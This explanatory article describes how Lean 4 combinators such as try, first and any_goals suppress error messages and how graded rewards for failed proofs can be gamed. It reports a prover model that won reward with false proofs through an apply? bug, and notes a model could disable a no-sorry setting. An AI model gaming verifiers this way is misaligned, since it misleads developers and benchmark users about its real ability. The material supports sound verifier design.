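# Tactic combinators that hide errors, and how to reward failed formal proofs that use them

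## Tactics, error messages and rewards for failed proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. Lean, Isabelle and Coq are well-known examples. Lean 4, the current version of Lean, has become the usual choice for research on AI and mathematics. It has a large community library of results called Mathlib.

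AI developers train language models, known as provers, to write Lean proofs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and a training program turns the result into a numerical reward that shapes what the model writes next time. Because most attempts at a hard theorem fail, some training methods use the error messages from failed proofs to give some failures higher rewards than others. But a Lean proof can catch its own errors while it runs, so a model may get a higher reward by writing proofs that report fewer errors, without coming any closer to proving the theorem.

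### A proof and its goals

Provers mostly write Lean proofs as lists of tactics. A tactic is a command that transforms the current goals or closes them. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. The tactics chapter of Lean's own tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, begins with an example that has five tactics. With the hypotheses in a different order, it reads:

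```lean
theorem test (q p : Prop) (hq : q) (hp : p) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

In the first line, p and q are propositions, hp is a proof of p, and hq is a proof of q. The claim is p ∧ q ∧ p, which Lean parses as p ∧ (q ∧ p). The symbol ∧ means "and". The word `by` starts the tactic block.

The example uses only two tactics, `apply` and `exact`. According to Lean's tactic reference, `apply` matches the goal against the conclusion of a rule and returns a new goal for each premise that is still missing. The rule here, `And.intro`, has the premises A and B and the conclusion A ∧ B. The tactic `exact` closes the goal if the term after it proves exactly that goal, and fails otherwise. The goals change as follows.

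| Tactic | Goals still open afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start of the block) | p ∧ q ∧ p |
| `apply And.intro` | p, then q ∧ p |
| `exact hp` | q ∧ p |
| `apply And.intro` | q, then p |
| `exact hq` | p |
| `exact hp` | none |

Lean keeps the open goals in an ordered list. Most tactics act only on the first, which Lean's language reference calls the main goal, so the order of the lines in a proof matters.

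### Failed tactics and unfinished proofs

Every tactic either succeeds or fails. The Lean reference compares a failure to an exception in ordinary programming, which passes outward through the surrounding code until something handles it. If we swap the last two lines of the example, `exact hp` runs on the goal q and fails because hp does not prove q. Nothing in the script handles the failure, so Lean abandons the block, reports a type mismatch at that line and never runs the next one.

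If we put the lines back in order and delete the last one, all four remaining tactics succeed, but the goal p is still open when the block ends. A proof is finished only when no goals remain, so Lean reports an error headed "unsolved goals" and lists p with its hypotheses.

A tactic can succeed without helping the proof. In the tutorial's example, the goal is 2 + 3 = 5, which the tactic `rfl` closes at once. Another tactic, `generalize`, can replace the 3 with an arbitrary number x. This also succeeds, but the new goal, 2 + x = 5, is unprovable because it is false unless x is 3. Lean only guarantees that a proof of the new goal would also yield a proof of the old one.

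Lean can continue through a proof after a tactic fails. The tactic `case` selects one goal by name and runs a block of tactics on it. If the tactics in the block fail, Lean records the error, closes the goal with a placeholder and continues with the next line, so one script can report several errors. Combinators give the script's author more control, because they run other tactics and determine what happens when those tactics succeed or fail. The simplest is `try`, which runs a tactic and succeeds even if that tactic fails, so Lean never reports the error.

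### The message log

Lean processes a proof in two main stages, described in its reference chapter on compilation. The first, elaboration, runs the tactics and translates the script into a proof term, a formal object in Lean's small core language that contains the complete argument. The kernel, a small and separate type checker, then checks the term.

Because of this division, a bug in a tactic can at worst produce a confusing message. It cannot make Lean accept a wrong proof, and neither can a script that catches its own errors. Catching errors changes what Lean reports about a failure, but an unfinished proof stays unfinished, and a sound check will still reach the right verdict on whether the script proved the theorem.

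Those reports go into the message log, which holds errors, warnings and informational output. Some errors, called specific errors here, identify a cause, such as an unknown lemma, a type mismatch, or a call to `linarith` (a tactic for linear inequalities) that found no proof. The unsolved-goals error lists the open goals without giving a reason why they are open.

Most warnings are harmless, such as one about an unused variable. The important exception is the warning about `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it, so that people can leave a gap and come back later. A Lean community chapter on writing tactics shows its effect on the log with the false statement 1 = 2. The chapter first defines a tactic that only prints the goal, and Lean reports that 1 = 2 is unsolved. It then defines one that closes the goal the way `sorry` does, and the error disappears. The resulting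 proof term contains `sorryAx`, an axiom that "proves" any statement. Because an incomplete proof can produce a log without errors, whoever computes the verdict must also check for `sorry`.

Training requires this information for thousands of scripts at a time, so developers place a server between Lean and the training program. In *Kimina Lean Server*, Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues (2025) describe one they built for reinforcement learning. It runs many copies of Lean in parallel, with Mathlib already in memory. The training program sends a list of scripts and gets back Lean's messages and the running time for each. On request, the server also returns data from which the program can work out the goals before and after every tactic. In a test on 64 processor cores, it checked 9,419 finished proofs in just under eight minutes.

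The server is built on the Lean REPL, a program that takes in Lean code and returns structured data. According to the REPL's documentation, each message in the reply has a severity and a position in the script, and a separate list gives every `sorry` with its goal. A reward rule can easily count the errors in this data, sort them by type or find the first one. But the messages don't include errors that a combinator caught.

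### How a prover learns from its attempts

A typical training set-up is that of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover*. For each theorem the model writes 32 complete proofs. Lean checks them all, and each one receives a reward. The training method, GRPO (short for group relative policy optimisation), then compares the 32 attempts with one another. It does this by group standardisation. If the rewards of the G attempts at one theorem are r₁ to r_G, attempt i gets the advantage

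$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The size of the advantage sets how hard it pushes. Zhang and colleagues also limit each update: once the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) has moved 20% in the favoured direction, there is no further gain from moving it.

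Suppose 4 of the 32 attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other 28 earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each successful proof has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failed one about −0.38. The numbers chosen for success and failure do not matter, because the advantage measures how an attempt did relative to the others in its group. If failures earned −1, for example, the mean and standard deviation would change too, and the advantages would be the same.

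### Binary and graded rewards

Zhang and colleagues use a binary reward. A proof that Lean fully validates earns the reward for success, even if it produces warnings. Any other attempt earns the penalty, whether it failed because of a type mismatch, an infinite loop or an unsolved goal. A model therefore gains nothing by hiding an error in a proof that fails anyway.

Binary rewards work poorly on hard problems, where all 32 attempts at a theorem often fail. When they do, the rewards are all equal, so each reward minus the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the theorem. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, all 32 attempts will fail about 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues allow up to 8,192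 tokens per attempt, so a failed group can use more than 260,000 tokens.

One way to avoid this is to select the problems. Zhang and colleagues kept theorems for which the number of successes in 32 attempts fell within a set range. A range that starts above zero removes the theorems the model cannot yet prove, which are probably the ones developers most want it to learn from.

The alternative is a graded reward, which also ranks failed proofs against each other. It might use the number of errors in the log, their type or their position. A binary reward treats a failed proof that may have the right plan and a single misspelt lemma the same as one that is nonsense from the first line. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, argue for using more of what Lean returns. They keep the binary reward for the whole proof and add a score for each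 tactic. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get one value, and the tactic with the first error and all those after it get another. They regard a tactic without an error as a verified step even if it leaves goals open. This is logically correct, but the `generalize` example shows that such a step can mean little for progress.

Researchers who search for proofs with a model they are not training have the same complaint about binary feedback. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, guide their search partly by the share of attempts that compile. Because a good intermediate step may not lead to a working proof straight away, they add a score from a second language model that rates whether the step looks promising. This score is only a model's estimate and can be wrong, but unlike rewards based on the error log, it does not require the log to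 be a fair record of what went wrong.

### The same failure with two different logs

One example is a theorem with three easy parts: if x = 2, then x is less than 3, less than 4 and less than 5. Here is a failed attempt to prove it.

```lean
theorem small (x : Nat) (h : x = 2) : x < 3 ∧ x < 4 ∧ x < 5 := by
  refine ⟨?a, ?b, ?c⟩
  case a => exact h
  case b => exact h
  case c => exact h
```

The `refine` line splits the claim into three goals named a, b and c, and the script then uses `exact h` on each one. This fails all three times because h proves x = 2, which is not the same statement as x < 3 or either of the other goals. `case` lets Lean continue after a failure, so the log contains three type mismatch errors, each with its line number.

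The second attempt makes the same mistake in fewer words.

```lean
theorem small (x : Nat) (h : x = 2) : x < 3 ∧ x < 4 ∧ x < 5 := by
  refine ⟨?a, ?b, ?c⟩
  all_goals try exact h
```

The combinator `all_goals` runs the tactic after it on every open goal. Again `exact h` fails three times, but now `try` catches each failure. The block ends with a, b and c still open, and the log contains one unsolved-goals error that lists all three. The type mismatches are now masked errors, which are errors that occurred while the proof ran but that Lean never reported. Writing a proof that masks errors, intentionally or not, is error suppression.

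People have good reasons to write the second kind of script. They often use `try` to clear the easy goals before turning to the rest. If `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, replaced `exact h`, both scripts would be finished proofs, and the shorter one would arguably be better style.

The two attempts proved equally little, and a binary reward gives them the same score. But a graded reward that deducts a point for each logged error scores the second attempt two points higher.

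## What each combinator does with a failure

When something goes wrong in a tactic, Lean can throw an error, which stops the script unless a combinator catches it. Lean can instead log the error, fill the gap with a placeholder and continue. What a combinator hides depends on which of these happens.

### Catching an error

Before a combinator such as `try` runs a tactic, Lean saves the current state. If the tactic throws an error, Lean restores that state, and what happens next depends on the combinator.

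According to *The Tactic Language*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, Lean has no operator that distinguishes between reasons for failure, so a combinator cannot be limited to certain errors. Someone who writes `try linarith` probably expects `linarith` to fail on some goals and wants to continue when it does. But `try exact some_lemma h` also catches the error raised when `some_lemma` doesn't exist, which a careful author would not want.

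The saved state includes the message log. According to a warning in Lean's documentation of its tactic framework, catching an exception "backtracks the state including error messages". Anything the failed tactic had already logged is therefore also lost, and a program that reads the log afterwards cannot recover it.

Massot (2026), in *Disappearing error message*, described a custom tactic that correctly reported an unknown variable. He then wrapped the same code in a block that caught any exception and immediately threw it again. This looks harmless, but the error message vanished and only a `sorry` remained. The likely cause is that Lean had logged the message before throwing the exception, so catching the exception erased it. A bug involving the search tactic `apply?` had a similar effect.

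By default, Lean's `try` and `first` do not catch timeouts or recursion-depth errors, so a script that loops forever inside `try` still produces an error.

### Error recovery

Lean has a setting called `recover`, normally on, which its documentation describes as enabling "error recovery" in some tactics. With the setting on, a script continues after a failure inside a bullet (`·`) or a `case` block, so people don't have to fix their proofs one mistake at a time.

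Lean also recovers from errors inside terms. If a script contains `exact foo h` and `foo` doesn't exist, Lean logs the unknown name, uses a placeholder for the term and moves on to the next line. But if `exact h` fails because `h` has the wrong type, the tactic throws an error and Lean abandons the rest of the block. Two mistakes that look equally serious can therefore lead to different numbers of errors in the log.

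Recovery can also create errors. In an example from van Doorn (2024), a `have` line, which introduces an intermediate fact, contained a type error. Lean logged the error and closed the whole goal with a placeholder. The next line, `assumption`, which looks for a hypothesis that proves the goal, then failed because there was no goal left. It would have worked if Lean had kept the new fact. When van Doorn wrote the same faulty term inside its own `by` block, Lean logged only one error.

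Lean's developers have changed recovery several times, so the same script can produce different logs in different versions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.8.0* (2024) release notes include an improvement to how `have` recovers. According to the reference's *Lean 4.14.0* (2024) release notes, `apply` and `simp` (a tactic that simplifies the goal with known lemmas) stopped disabling recovery so that editors could show better help when a term contains an error. Such changes can affect a reward that counts errors.

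Recovery is a problem for `first`, which tries a list of alternatives in order. Consider this proof:

```lean
example (x : Nat) (h : x = 2) : x < 3 ∧ x < 4 := by
  first
    | constructor
      · exact h
      · exact h
    | omega
```

The tactic `constructor` splits the claim into two goals, and `exact h` is wrong for both. With recovery on, each bullet would log a type mismatch and close its goal with a placeholder. No error would reach `first`, so it would accept this alternative and never run `omega`, which can prove the theorem.

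Lean avoids this by turning off error recovery for every alternative in `first` except the last. The first bullet then throws its error, Lean restores the state from before `constructor`, and `omega` finishes the proof. No alternative follows the last one, so Lean runs it with whatever recovery setting applies outside `first`.

Breitner (2023), in *Catching all tactic errors*, ran into the same problem when he wanted to test whether a tactic solves a goal. Catching exceptions wasn't enough, because bullets and braces log their errors without throwing them. Nor could he search the finished proof for `sorry`, because he wanted to allow any `sorry` the user had written. Kyle Miller, a Lean developer, pointed him to `withoutRecover`, which turns recovery off. Miller added that Lean marks the placeholders it creates itself, so a program can tell them from a user's own `sorry`.

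### `try` and `first`

`try t` is shorthand for `first | t | skip`, where `skip` does nothing and always succeeds. If `t` fails, Lean restores the earlier state and runs `skip`.

If `t` is a sequence of tactics and one of them fails, `try t` undoes the whole sequence. For example, if `constructor` works but `exact h` fails in `try (constructor; exact h)`, Lean also undoes `constructor` and restores the original goal. If `try constructor` and `try exact h` are on separate lines, the two new goals stay open. The unsolved-goals error at the end therefore lists different goals in the two cases, although the same tactic failed.

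`first` stops at the first alternative that succeeds. But success only means that the alternative threw no error. It does not mean that it closed the goal:

```lean
example (x : Nat) (h : x = 2) : x < 3 ∧ x < 4 := by
  first
    | constructor
    | omega
```

This proof fails because `constructor` succeeds and leaves two goals open, so `omega` never runs. Lean doesn't go back to try `omega` when it later finds the open goals. The author can fix this by putting `omega` first, or by writing `constructor; done` as the first alternative. `done` fails if any goals remain, so `first` tries `omega` next. The same problem often occurs with `simp`, which can succeed by rewriting a goal slightly without closing it.

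If every alternative fails, `first` keeps only the error from the last one, although users have written variants that report every caught error. The order of the alternatives therefore determines which error Lean logs. Suppose a model writes one alternative with an invented lemma and another with `linarith`, and both fail. The log contains an ordinary `linarith` failure if `linarith` comes last, but an unknown identifier if the invented lemma does. A reward that penalises unknown identifiers more heavily would give the two orderings different scores.

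### `all_goals` and `<;>`

According to the reference manual, `all_goals t` fails if `t` fails on any open goal. It behaves this way inside an alternative of `first` that runs with recovery off, so a single failure makes Lean undo the whole alternative, including the work on goals that `t` had closed.

With recovery on, `all_goals` handles failures more like a series of bullets does. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.15.0* (2025) release notes list a change that makes `all_goals` admit goals on failure, meaning it closes them with a placeholder. In current versions, a tactic that fails on three goals should therefore leave three errors in the log, all at the same position because the tactic appears only once in the script. Logs from older versions may differ.

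`t <;> s` runs t on the main goal, then runs s on each goal that t produces. According to Lean's documentation, `<;>` expands to `all_goals`, so it treats errors from s the same way `all_goals` does. If t and s were on separate lines, s would act only on the first goal.

If t leaves no goals, s never runs. Lean accepts the following proof even though the lemma doesn't exist:

```lean
example (x : Nat) (h : x = 2) : x < 3 := by
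  omega <;> exact no_such_lemma
```

Lean checks the syntax of the tactic after `<;>` but looks up names in it only when it runs the tactic. `all_goals exact no_such_lemma` on its own line after `omega` would also pass, because there are no goals left to run `exact` on. Most ordinary tactics fail if there is nothing left to prove.

`<;>` and `all_goals` hide errors only when the author combines them with a combinator such as `try`. By themselves they can increase the number of logged errors, because one faulty tactic can fail on many goals.

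### `any_goals` and `repeat`

`any_goals t` also runs `t` on every goal, but it keeps going when `t` fails. According to the manual, it is like `all_goals try t`, except that it fails if `t` fails on every goal.

With `any_goals`, one easy goal is enough to hide all the other failures. Suppose the hypothesis `h` proves `x = 2`, and the open goals are `x < 3`, `x = 2` and `x < 4`. `any_goals exact h` closes the middle goal, leaves the other two unchanged and logs nothing about them. Without the middle goal, the same line fails, and Lean reports only a general error that the tactic failed on all goals, without the type mismatches.

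`repeat t` runs t repeatedly until it fails. Lean undoes the failed run and keeps the results of the earlier ones. This failure is normal, because the loop has no other way to stop. But `repeat` also succeeds if t fails on the first run, in which case it has the same effect as a `try` that caught an error.

If t never fails, the loop never ends. `repeat (all_goals t)` can do this even after the proof is complete, because `all_goals` succeeds when there are no goals. Lean eventually reports a maximum recursion depth error, which `repeat` doesn't catch. Among the related combinators in the manual, `repeat' t` applies t to each goal and then to any new goals it creates, and `repeat1' t` does the same but fails if t fails on every initial goal.

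The table gives the rules for the six combinators. It leaves out timeouts and recursion errors.

| Combinator | Fails when | What Lean undoes after a failure | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| `try t` | never | everything t did | none |
| `first \| t \| s` | t and s both fail | everything the failed alternative did | the error from s, if both fail |
| `t <;> s` | t fails, or s fails on any goal from t | with recovery off, the enclosing combinator undoes everything | with recovery on, one for each goal where s throws an error |
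| `all_goals t` | t fails on any goal | same as for `<;>` | with recovery on, one for each goal where t throws an error |
| `any_goals t` | t fails on every goal | what t did on each goal where it failed | none, or one general error if t fails everywhere |
| `repeat t` | never | the run of t that failed | none |

### Where Lean puts the unsolved-goals error

Lean usually reports a specific error at the tactic or term that caused it. An unsolved-goals error means something is missing, so Lean reports it at the start of the block that should have closed the goals.

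If a whole proof is unfinished, the error appears at the word `by`, as in the empty proof shown in Lean's release notes. If a `have` line contains its own unfinished `by` block, the error appears at the inner `by`. For a `case` block, according to the framework's documentation, the error covers the arrow `=>` and the tactics after it. Similarly, the error for a bullet starts at the dot. If an author writes `done` to check that a proof is complete, and it isn't, the error appears at `done`.

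An unsolved-goals error at the main `by` therefore comes before every tactic in the proof, although Lean only detects the problem at the end. Rewards such as Kim and Yun's depend on the position of the first error, so their designer has to choose where to place this one. If it stays at `by`, no tactics come before it, even if most of the proof was sound. If it is moved to the end of the block, every tactic comes before it.

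If a tactic throws an error that nothing catches, Lean abandons the block before it checks for open goals. An unsolved-goals error at `by` therefore means that Lean reached the end of the block. Either every tactic worked and the author stopped too early, or a combinator caught the failures, and the message looks the same in both cases.

Lean treats the unsolved-goals error differently from others. Its auto-try feature suggests ways to complete an unfinished proof. According to the documentation, it makes no suggestions if the log contains any other kind of error, to avoid distracting someone who is fixing a broken proof. Adding `try` to a broken proof might trigger suggestions, because Lean now treats the proof as unfinished.

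### One wrong proof in five versions

The following theorem is true, but all three steps of the proof are wrong. It uses real numbers and `linarith`, so it needs Mathlib.

```lean
theorem powers (x : ℝ) (h : x = 2) :
    3 < x^2 ∧ x^2 < 5 ∧ x^3 < 9 := by
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · exact three_lt_sq h
  · linarith
  · exact h
```

`three_lt_sq` is an invented lemma name. `linarith` fails because it treats x² as an unknown unrelated to x. The last step fails because h proves x = 2, which is not the goal. None of these tactics would work on any of the three goals, so running one on a different goal cannot prove it by accident. Lean logs all three errors because each bullet recovers from its own.

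The simplest way to suppress the errors is to put `try` inside each bullet:

```lean
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · try exact three_lt_sq h
  · try linarith
  · try exact h
```

The specific errors disappear, but each bullet still has to close its goal, so the log contains three unsolved-goals errors, one at each bullet's dot. The number of errors hasn't changed, but they no longer show what caused the failures.

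If the author also removes the bullets, Lean checks for open goals only once:

```lean
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  try exact three_lt_sq h
  try linarith
  try exact h
```

There is now a single error at `by`, which lists all three goals. The script also no longer does what its author probably intended, because the first `try` leaves the goal 3 < x² open. The next two lines therefore run on that goal too, and no tactic runs on the other two.

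The third way is to put the tactics in a `first` and run it on every goal:

```lean
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩ <;>
  first
    | exact three_lt_sq h
    | linarith
    | exact h
```

All three alternatives fail on all three goals, for nine failures in total. On each goal, `first` discards two errors and throws the last. Because of how `<;>` recovers, current Lean should log three type mismatches, all at the final `exact h`. The invented lemma doesn't appear in the log. A program that removed duplicate errors at the same position would count only one.

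Finally, the author can put one `try` around the whole original proof:

```lean
  try
    refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
    · exact three_lt_sq h
    · linarith
    · exact h
```

Recovery is now off, so the first bullet throws its error and the other two never run. Lean undoes everything, including the `refine`. The single error at `by` shows the full original statement, as if the proof had been empty.

| Version | Errors in the log | Position | Masked errors |
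|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bullets | unknown identifier, failed `linarith`, type mismatch | at each tactic | 0 |
| `try` in each bullet | 3 unsolved-goals errors | at each bullet | 3 |
| `try` without bullets | 1 unsolved-goals error | at `by` | 3 |
| `<;>` with `first` | 3 type mismatches | all at the last alternative | 6 |
| One `try` around the proof | 1 unsolved-goals error | at `by` | 1 |

The number of errors in the log is a poor guide to how much a script hides. The version with the most masked errors logs as many errors as the plain proof. The version with one `try` around everything has only one masked error, because its other faulty steps never ran.

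### Why people use these combinators

Proofs often split into many similar cases. A statement about the days of the week has seven, and `cases d <;> simp` can prove all of them in one line if `simp` works on each. When it works on only some, the author can add `try` and prove the rest separately.

Some of Lean's own tactics contain a `try`. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference* defines `exists`, which supplies an example to prove that something exists, as a `refine` followed by `try trivial`. If `trivial` can't finish the proof, the remaining goal stays open. A script can therefore catch an error without containing the word `try`, and a text search for `try` would miss this.

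Lean's developers don't always want a tactic to ignore failures by default, though. `mvcgen`, a tactic for proving programs correct, generates a list of conditions and can run another tactic on each. According to Lean's release notes, `mvcgen` now fails if that other tactic fails on any condition. Users who prefer the old behaviour can write `try` before that other tactic, which at least makes the choice visible. According to other Lean release notes, the developers also added `try`, `first`, `any_goals`, `all_goals` and `<;>` to the interactive mode of `grind`, a general-purpose automated prover.

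Fallbacks also help proofs keep working when the library changes. Mathlib's contributors regularly rename lemmas, so a proof that has to work with two versions of Mathlib can list both names in a `first`, and Lean will use whichever one exists. The `first` is there to catch the unknown-identifier error when a name is missing.

A model that writes a complete proof in one attempt has another reason to use these combinators, because it can't see the goals after each step or check whether it remembers a lemma's name correctly. Listing `linarith`, `nlinarith` (a version that also handles some products) and `positivity` (which proves that expressions are positive) in one `first` gives it three chances instead of one. This can help it prove more theorems even under a binary reward, so frequent use of these combinators is only weak evidence that a model has learned to hide its errors.

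### The same idea in Rocq and Isabelle

These combinators go back to LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. They created the programming language ML to write its tactics, and called functions that combine tactics "tacticals". LCF already had tacticals for running one tactic after another, trying an alternative after a failure and repeating a tactic. *The tactic language*, a chapter of an older manual for Rocq (formerly Coq), lists close equivalents, including `try`, `repeat`, `||`, `+` and `;`. The semicolon works like Lean's `<;>`. The operator `||` moves to its second tactic if the first makes no progress, so it is stricter than Lean's `first`, and `+` can return to its second tactic if a later step fails. The current Rocq manual describes this tactic language as "error-prone and fragile". Rocq normally stops at the first error when it compiles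 a file, but the editing tools CoqIDE and coq-lsp have their own error recovery, according to a participant in the forum thread *Automatically treating failing proofs as if they were Admitted*. In Isabelle, a question mark after a proof method works like `try`, a vertical bar separates alternatives and a plus sign repeats a method. An Isabelle tactic returns a sequence of possible results, and an empty sequence means that it failed. This kind of failure has no error message, so a combinator has less to hide.

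## Failures that leave no error at all

When `try`, `first` or another combinator hides why a proof failed, the goal is still open at the end of the script, so Lean still reports an unsolved-goals error. Nothing in the script can catch that error, because the script has already finished. A `try` around a single bullet can catch that bullet's own unsolved-goals error, but Lean then undoes the bullet's work and the goal is open again.

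A script can also close a goal with a placeholder such as `sorry`, but Lean then logs a warning, unless it has already logged an error for the same gap. Every unfinished proof should therefore leave an error or a warning in the log, but in 2025 Lean users found some that left neither.

### DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs

In April 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover with 671 billion parameters, and a smaller version with 7 billion. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that they trained the prover with GRPO, using 32 attempts per theorem and a mainly binary reward. They tested both versions on Lean 4.9.0, which was then about ten months old.

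The larger version solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems written in Lean. The smaller version solved 13 that the larger one had not. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning. They noticed that it often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts a cardinal number (the size of a set) into a natural number, and they printed two of its proofs as examples.

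Jiang (2025) started a discussion of these results on the Lean community's forum, in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. Within a day, a participant pointed out that both printed proofs used the tactic `apply?` and proved almost nothing else.

`apply?` helps people who are still writing a proof by searching the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and listing them. If one of them proves the goal outright, `apply?` uses it. Otherwise it closes the goal with a placeholder, so that users don't get an unsolved-goals error for a goal they are working on. The proof search tool LeanTree blocks `apply?` by default because leaving it in a final proof has the same effect as writing `sorry` (*LeanTree*, 2025).

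One of the printed proofs is about an n × n matrix with orthogonal rows and entries that are all 1 or −1. The theorem states that if the matrix contains an a × b block of 1s, then ab is at most n. The model's proof rewrites ab and n using `Cardinal.toNat`, leaves the inequality between them to `apply?`, and then converts back. But that inequality is the whole theorem, and the proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal.

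Forum participants identified three such proofs. Two were the printed PutnamBench examples, and the third was a solution to a problem from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mostly high-school competition problems. They could not run the second PutnamBench proof as printed because of an indentation error, but it seems to use the same trick.

### How Lean lost its own messages

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the problem to a few lines. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, shortened them further:

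```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

`False` is a proposition with no proof, but Lean 4.9.0 processes this script without an error or a warning.

The second line matters because Lean sorts types into levels called universes, which prevent certain paradoxes. `Type _` refers to a universe without giving its level, so Lean introduces a variable for it. The theorem's statement doesn't contain this variable, and Lean should reject the proof for that reason. What happens instead is this:

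1. `apply?` finds no lemma that proves the goal and closes it with a placeholder. Lean marks the placeholder as "synthetic", which is supposed to mean that the log already contains an error for this gap.
2. The log contains no such error, because `apply?` never logged one.
3. Lean finds the stray universe variable and raises an error. The message for this error includes the proof, which contains the synthetic placeholder. Lean withholds such messages because they usually just repeat the consequences of an earlier error.
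4. The withheld error still stops Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean never reaches the step that adds the theorem to the environment, its record of everything defined and proved so far. The same step would have produced the warning about `sorry`.

The log contains 23 suggestions from `apply?`, but these are only informational messages. If a later line uses `f`, Lean reports an unknown identifier.

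The bug occurs only when a proof contains both the stray universe variable and `apply?`. Without the variable, Lean 4.9.0 warns about `sorry` as usual. The universe error appears if an ordinary `sorry` replaces `apply?`. `Cardinal.toNat` introduces a universe variable in the same way as `Type _`, which explains why it would appear in a proof about matrices.

The original example stopped working in Lean 4.13.0. The developers had moved the universe check later and added more error recovery, so Lean now adds the theorem and warns about `sorry`. Zhu then found a variant that worked in the newest versions of Lean, with `apply?` inside the type of a definition instead of its proof. The developers fixed this within days, and the fix shipped in version 4.20.0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) therefore describes all versions before 4.20.0 as affected.

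### How a binary reward can pay for a false proof

A binary reward normally gives a model no reason to hide errors, but here the missing messages changed the verdict. Huajian Xin, who worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, wrote in Jiang's thread that the previous prover's checking program relied on Lean's messages and that the new prover probably uses the same method. If so, a false proof of this kind earned the full reward of 1.

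Group standardisation makes this worse on hard theorems. If one attempt out of 32 passes and the rest fail, its advantage is about 5.6, roughly twice what each success gets when four pass. When the model can't otherwise prove a theorem, a single false proof that passes therefore gets the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

Zhu first thought the combination of `apply?` and a stray universe variable was a coincidence. He changed his mind because the smaller model used `Cardinal.toNat` in problems where it had no obvious purpose. Xin had not seen `apply?` in any proof by the previous prover. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, was surprised that the new model didn't use it more often, since it could "prove" anything. One possible reason is that `apply?` alone still triggers the warning, so the model had to produce `apply?` and the stray variable together before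 it got any reward.

The larger model's results mostly held up. George Tsoukalas, who checks submissions to PutnamBench, ran the model's 49 proofs through a strict checker called SafeVerify, and all passed. Two of the problems had faulty statements that made them much too easy, which reduced the count to 47 out of 657. Another participant ran SafeVerify on the published miniF2F solutions, and only the `apply?` proof was false.

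According to Jiang's thread, DeepSeek later revised its paper to acknowledge that the smaller model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and to say that the larger model did not show this behaviour. The miniF2F proof may be an exception. DeepSeek removed it from the published solutions and lowered the larger model's score in that category from 18 out of 18 to 17, which suggests that the larger model wrote it.

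### Whose bug was it?

Morrison described the problem as a "user interface bug". Lean had dropped an error message, but the kernel had not accepted a false theorem, and nobody could use `f` to prove anything else. Morrison compared it to a script that redefines `theorem` so that it does nothing. Lean would process a "proof" of `False` in that script without an error, but create no theorem. In Morrison's view, anyone who runs an AI pipeline or grades students automatically should check that the theorem exists.

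Rute replied that Lean needs a robust grading tool that is easy to use, because otherwise people won't bother with it. Several standard methods, including some that careful users rely on, had missed the false proofs.

Morrison was right that Lean's logic was never at risk. But a reward depends on whatever the training program reads, and a program that reads only the log can't distinguish a failed proof whose error message was dropped from a finished proof. As Rute pointed out, most developers of provers are not experts on Lean's internals and could not have predicted this bug.

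Participants also suggested changing Lean. Zhu wanted `apply?` to fail if no lemma proves the goal, which he thought would help people as well as models. Patrick Massot, a Mathlib contributor, objected to making Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents. Another suggestion was a setting that forbids `sorry` and new axioms. Mario Carneiro, a Lean expert, answered that this would work until a model learned to turn the setting off. Any such safeguard therefore has to be outside the script that the model writes.

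### Four checks on the verdict

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, worked out which of the available checks would have caught the false proofs. Compiling them with `lake build`, Lean's standard build command, would not have caught them. Zhu found that the build succeeded even with an option that treats warnings as failures. Judging a proof reliably requires four checks in addition to compiling it.

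The training program should first confirm that the theorem exists in Lean's environment, using a command such as `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For the false proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the command reports an unknown constant because Lean never added the theorem.

The program must also compare the theorem's statement with the original. A participant in Jiang's thread showed why with a script that appears to prove 2 = √2. The script first redefines `Real.sqrt` as a function that returns its input unchanged, so the statement becomes 2 = 2. The resulting theorem exists, is valid and uses no axioms, but it is not the original theorem. SafeVerify rejected the script because it compares statements after Lean has translated them into its core language, where the new definition is visible.

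The third requirement is that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Mathematicians who use Lean normally accept three: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. An unfinished proof depends on `sorryAx`, and the tactic `native_decide` adds an axiom that makes the proof rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, compiler bugs have made it possible to prove `False` with `native_decide`.

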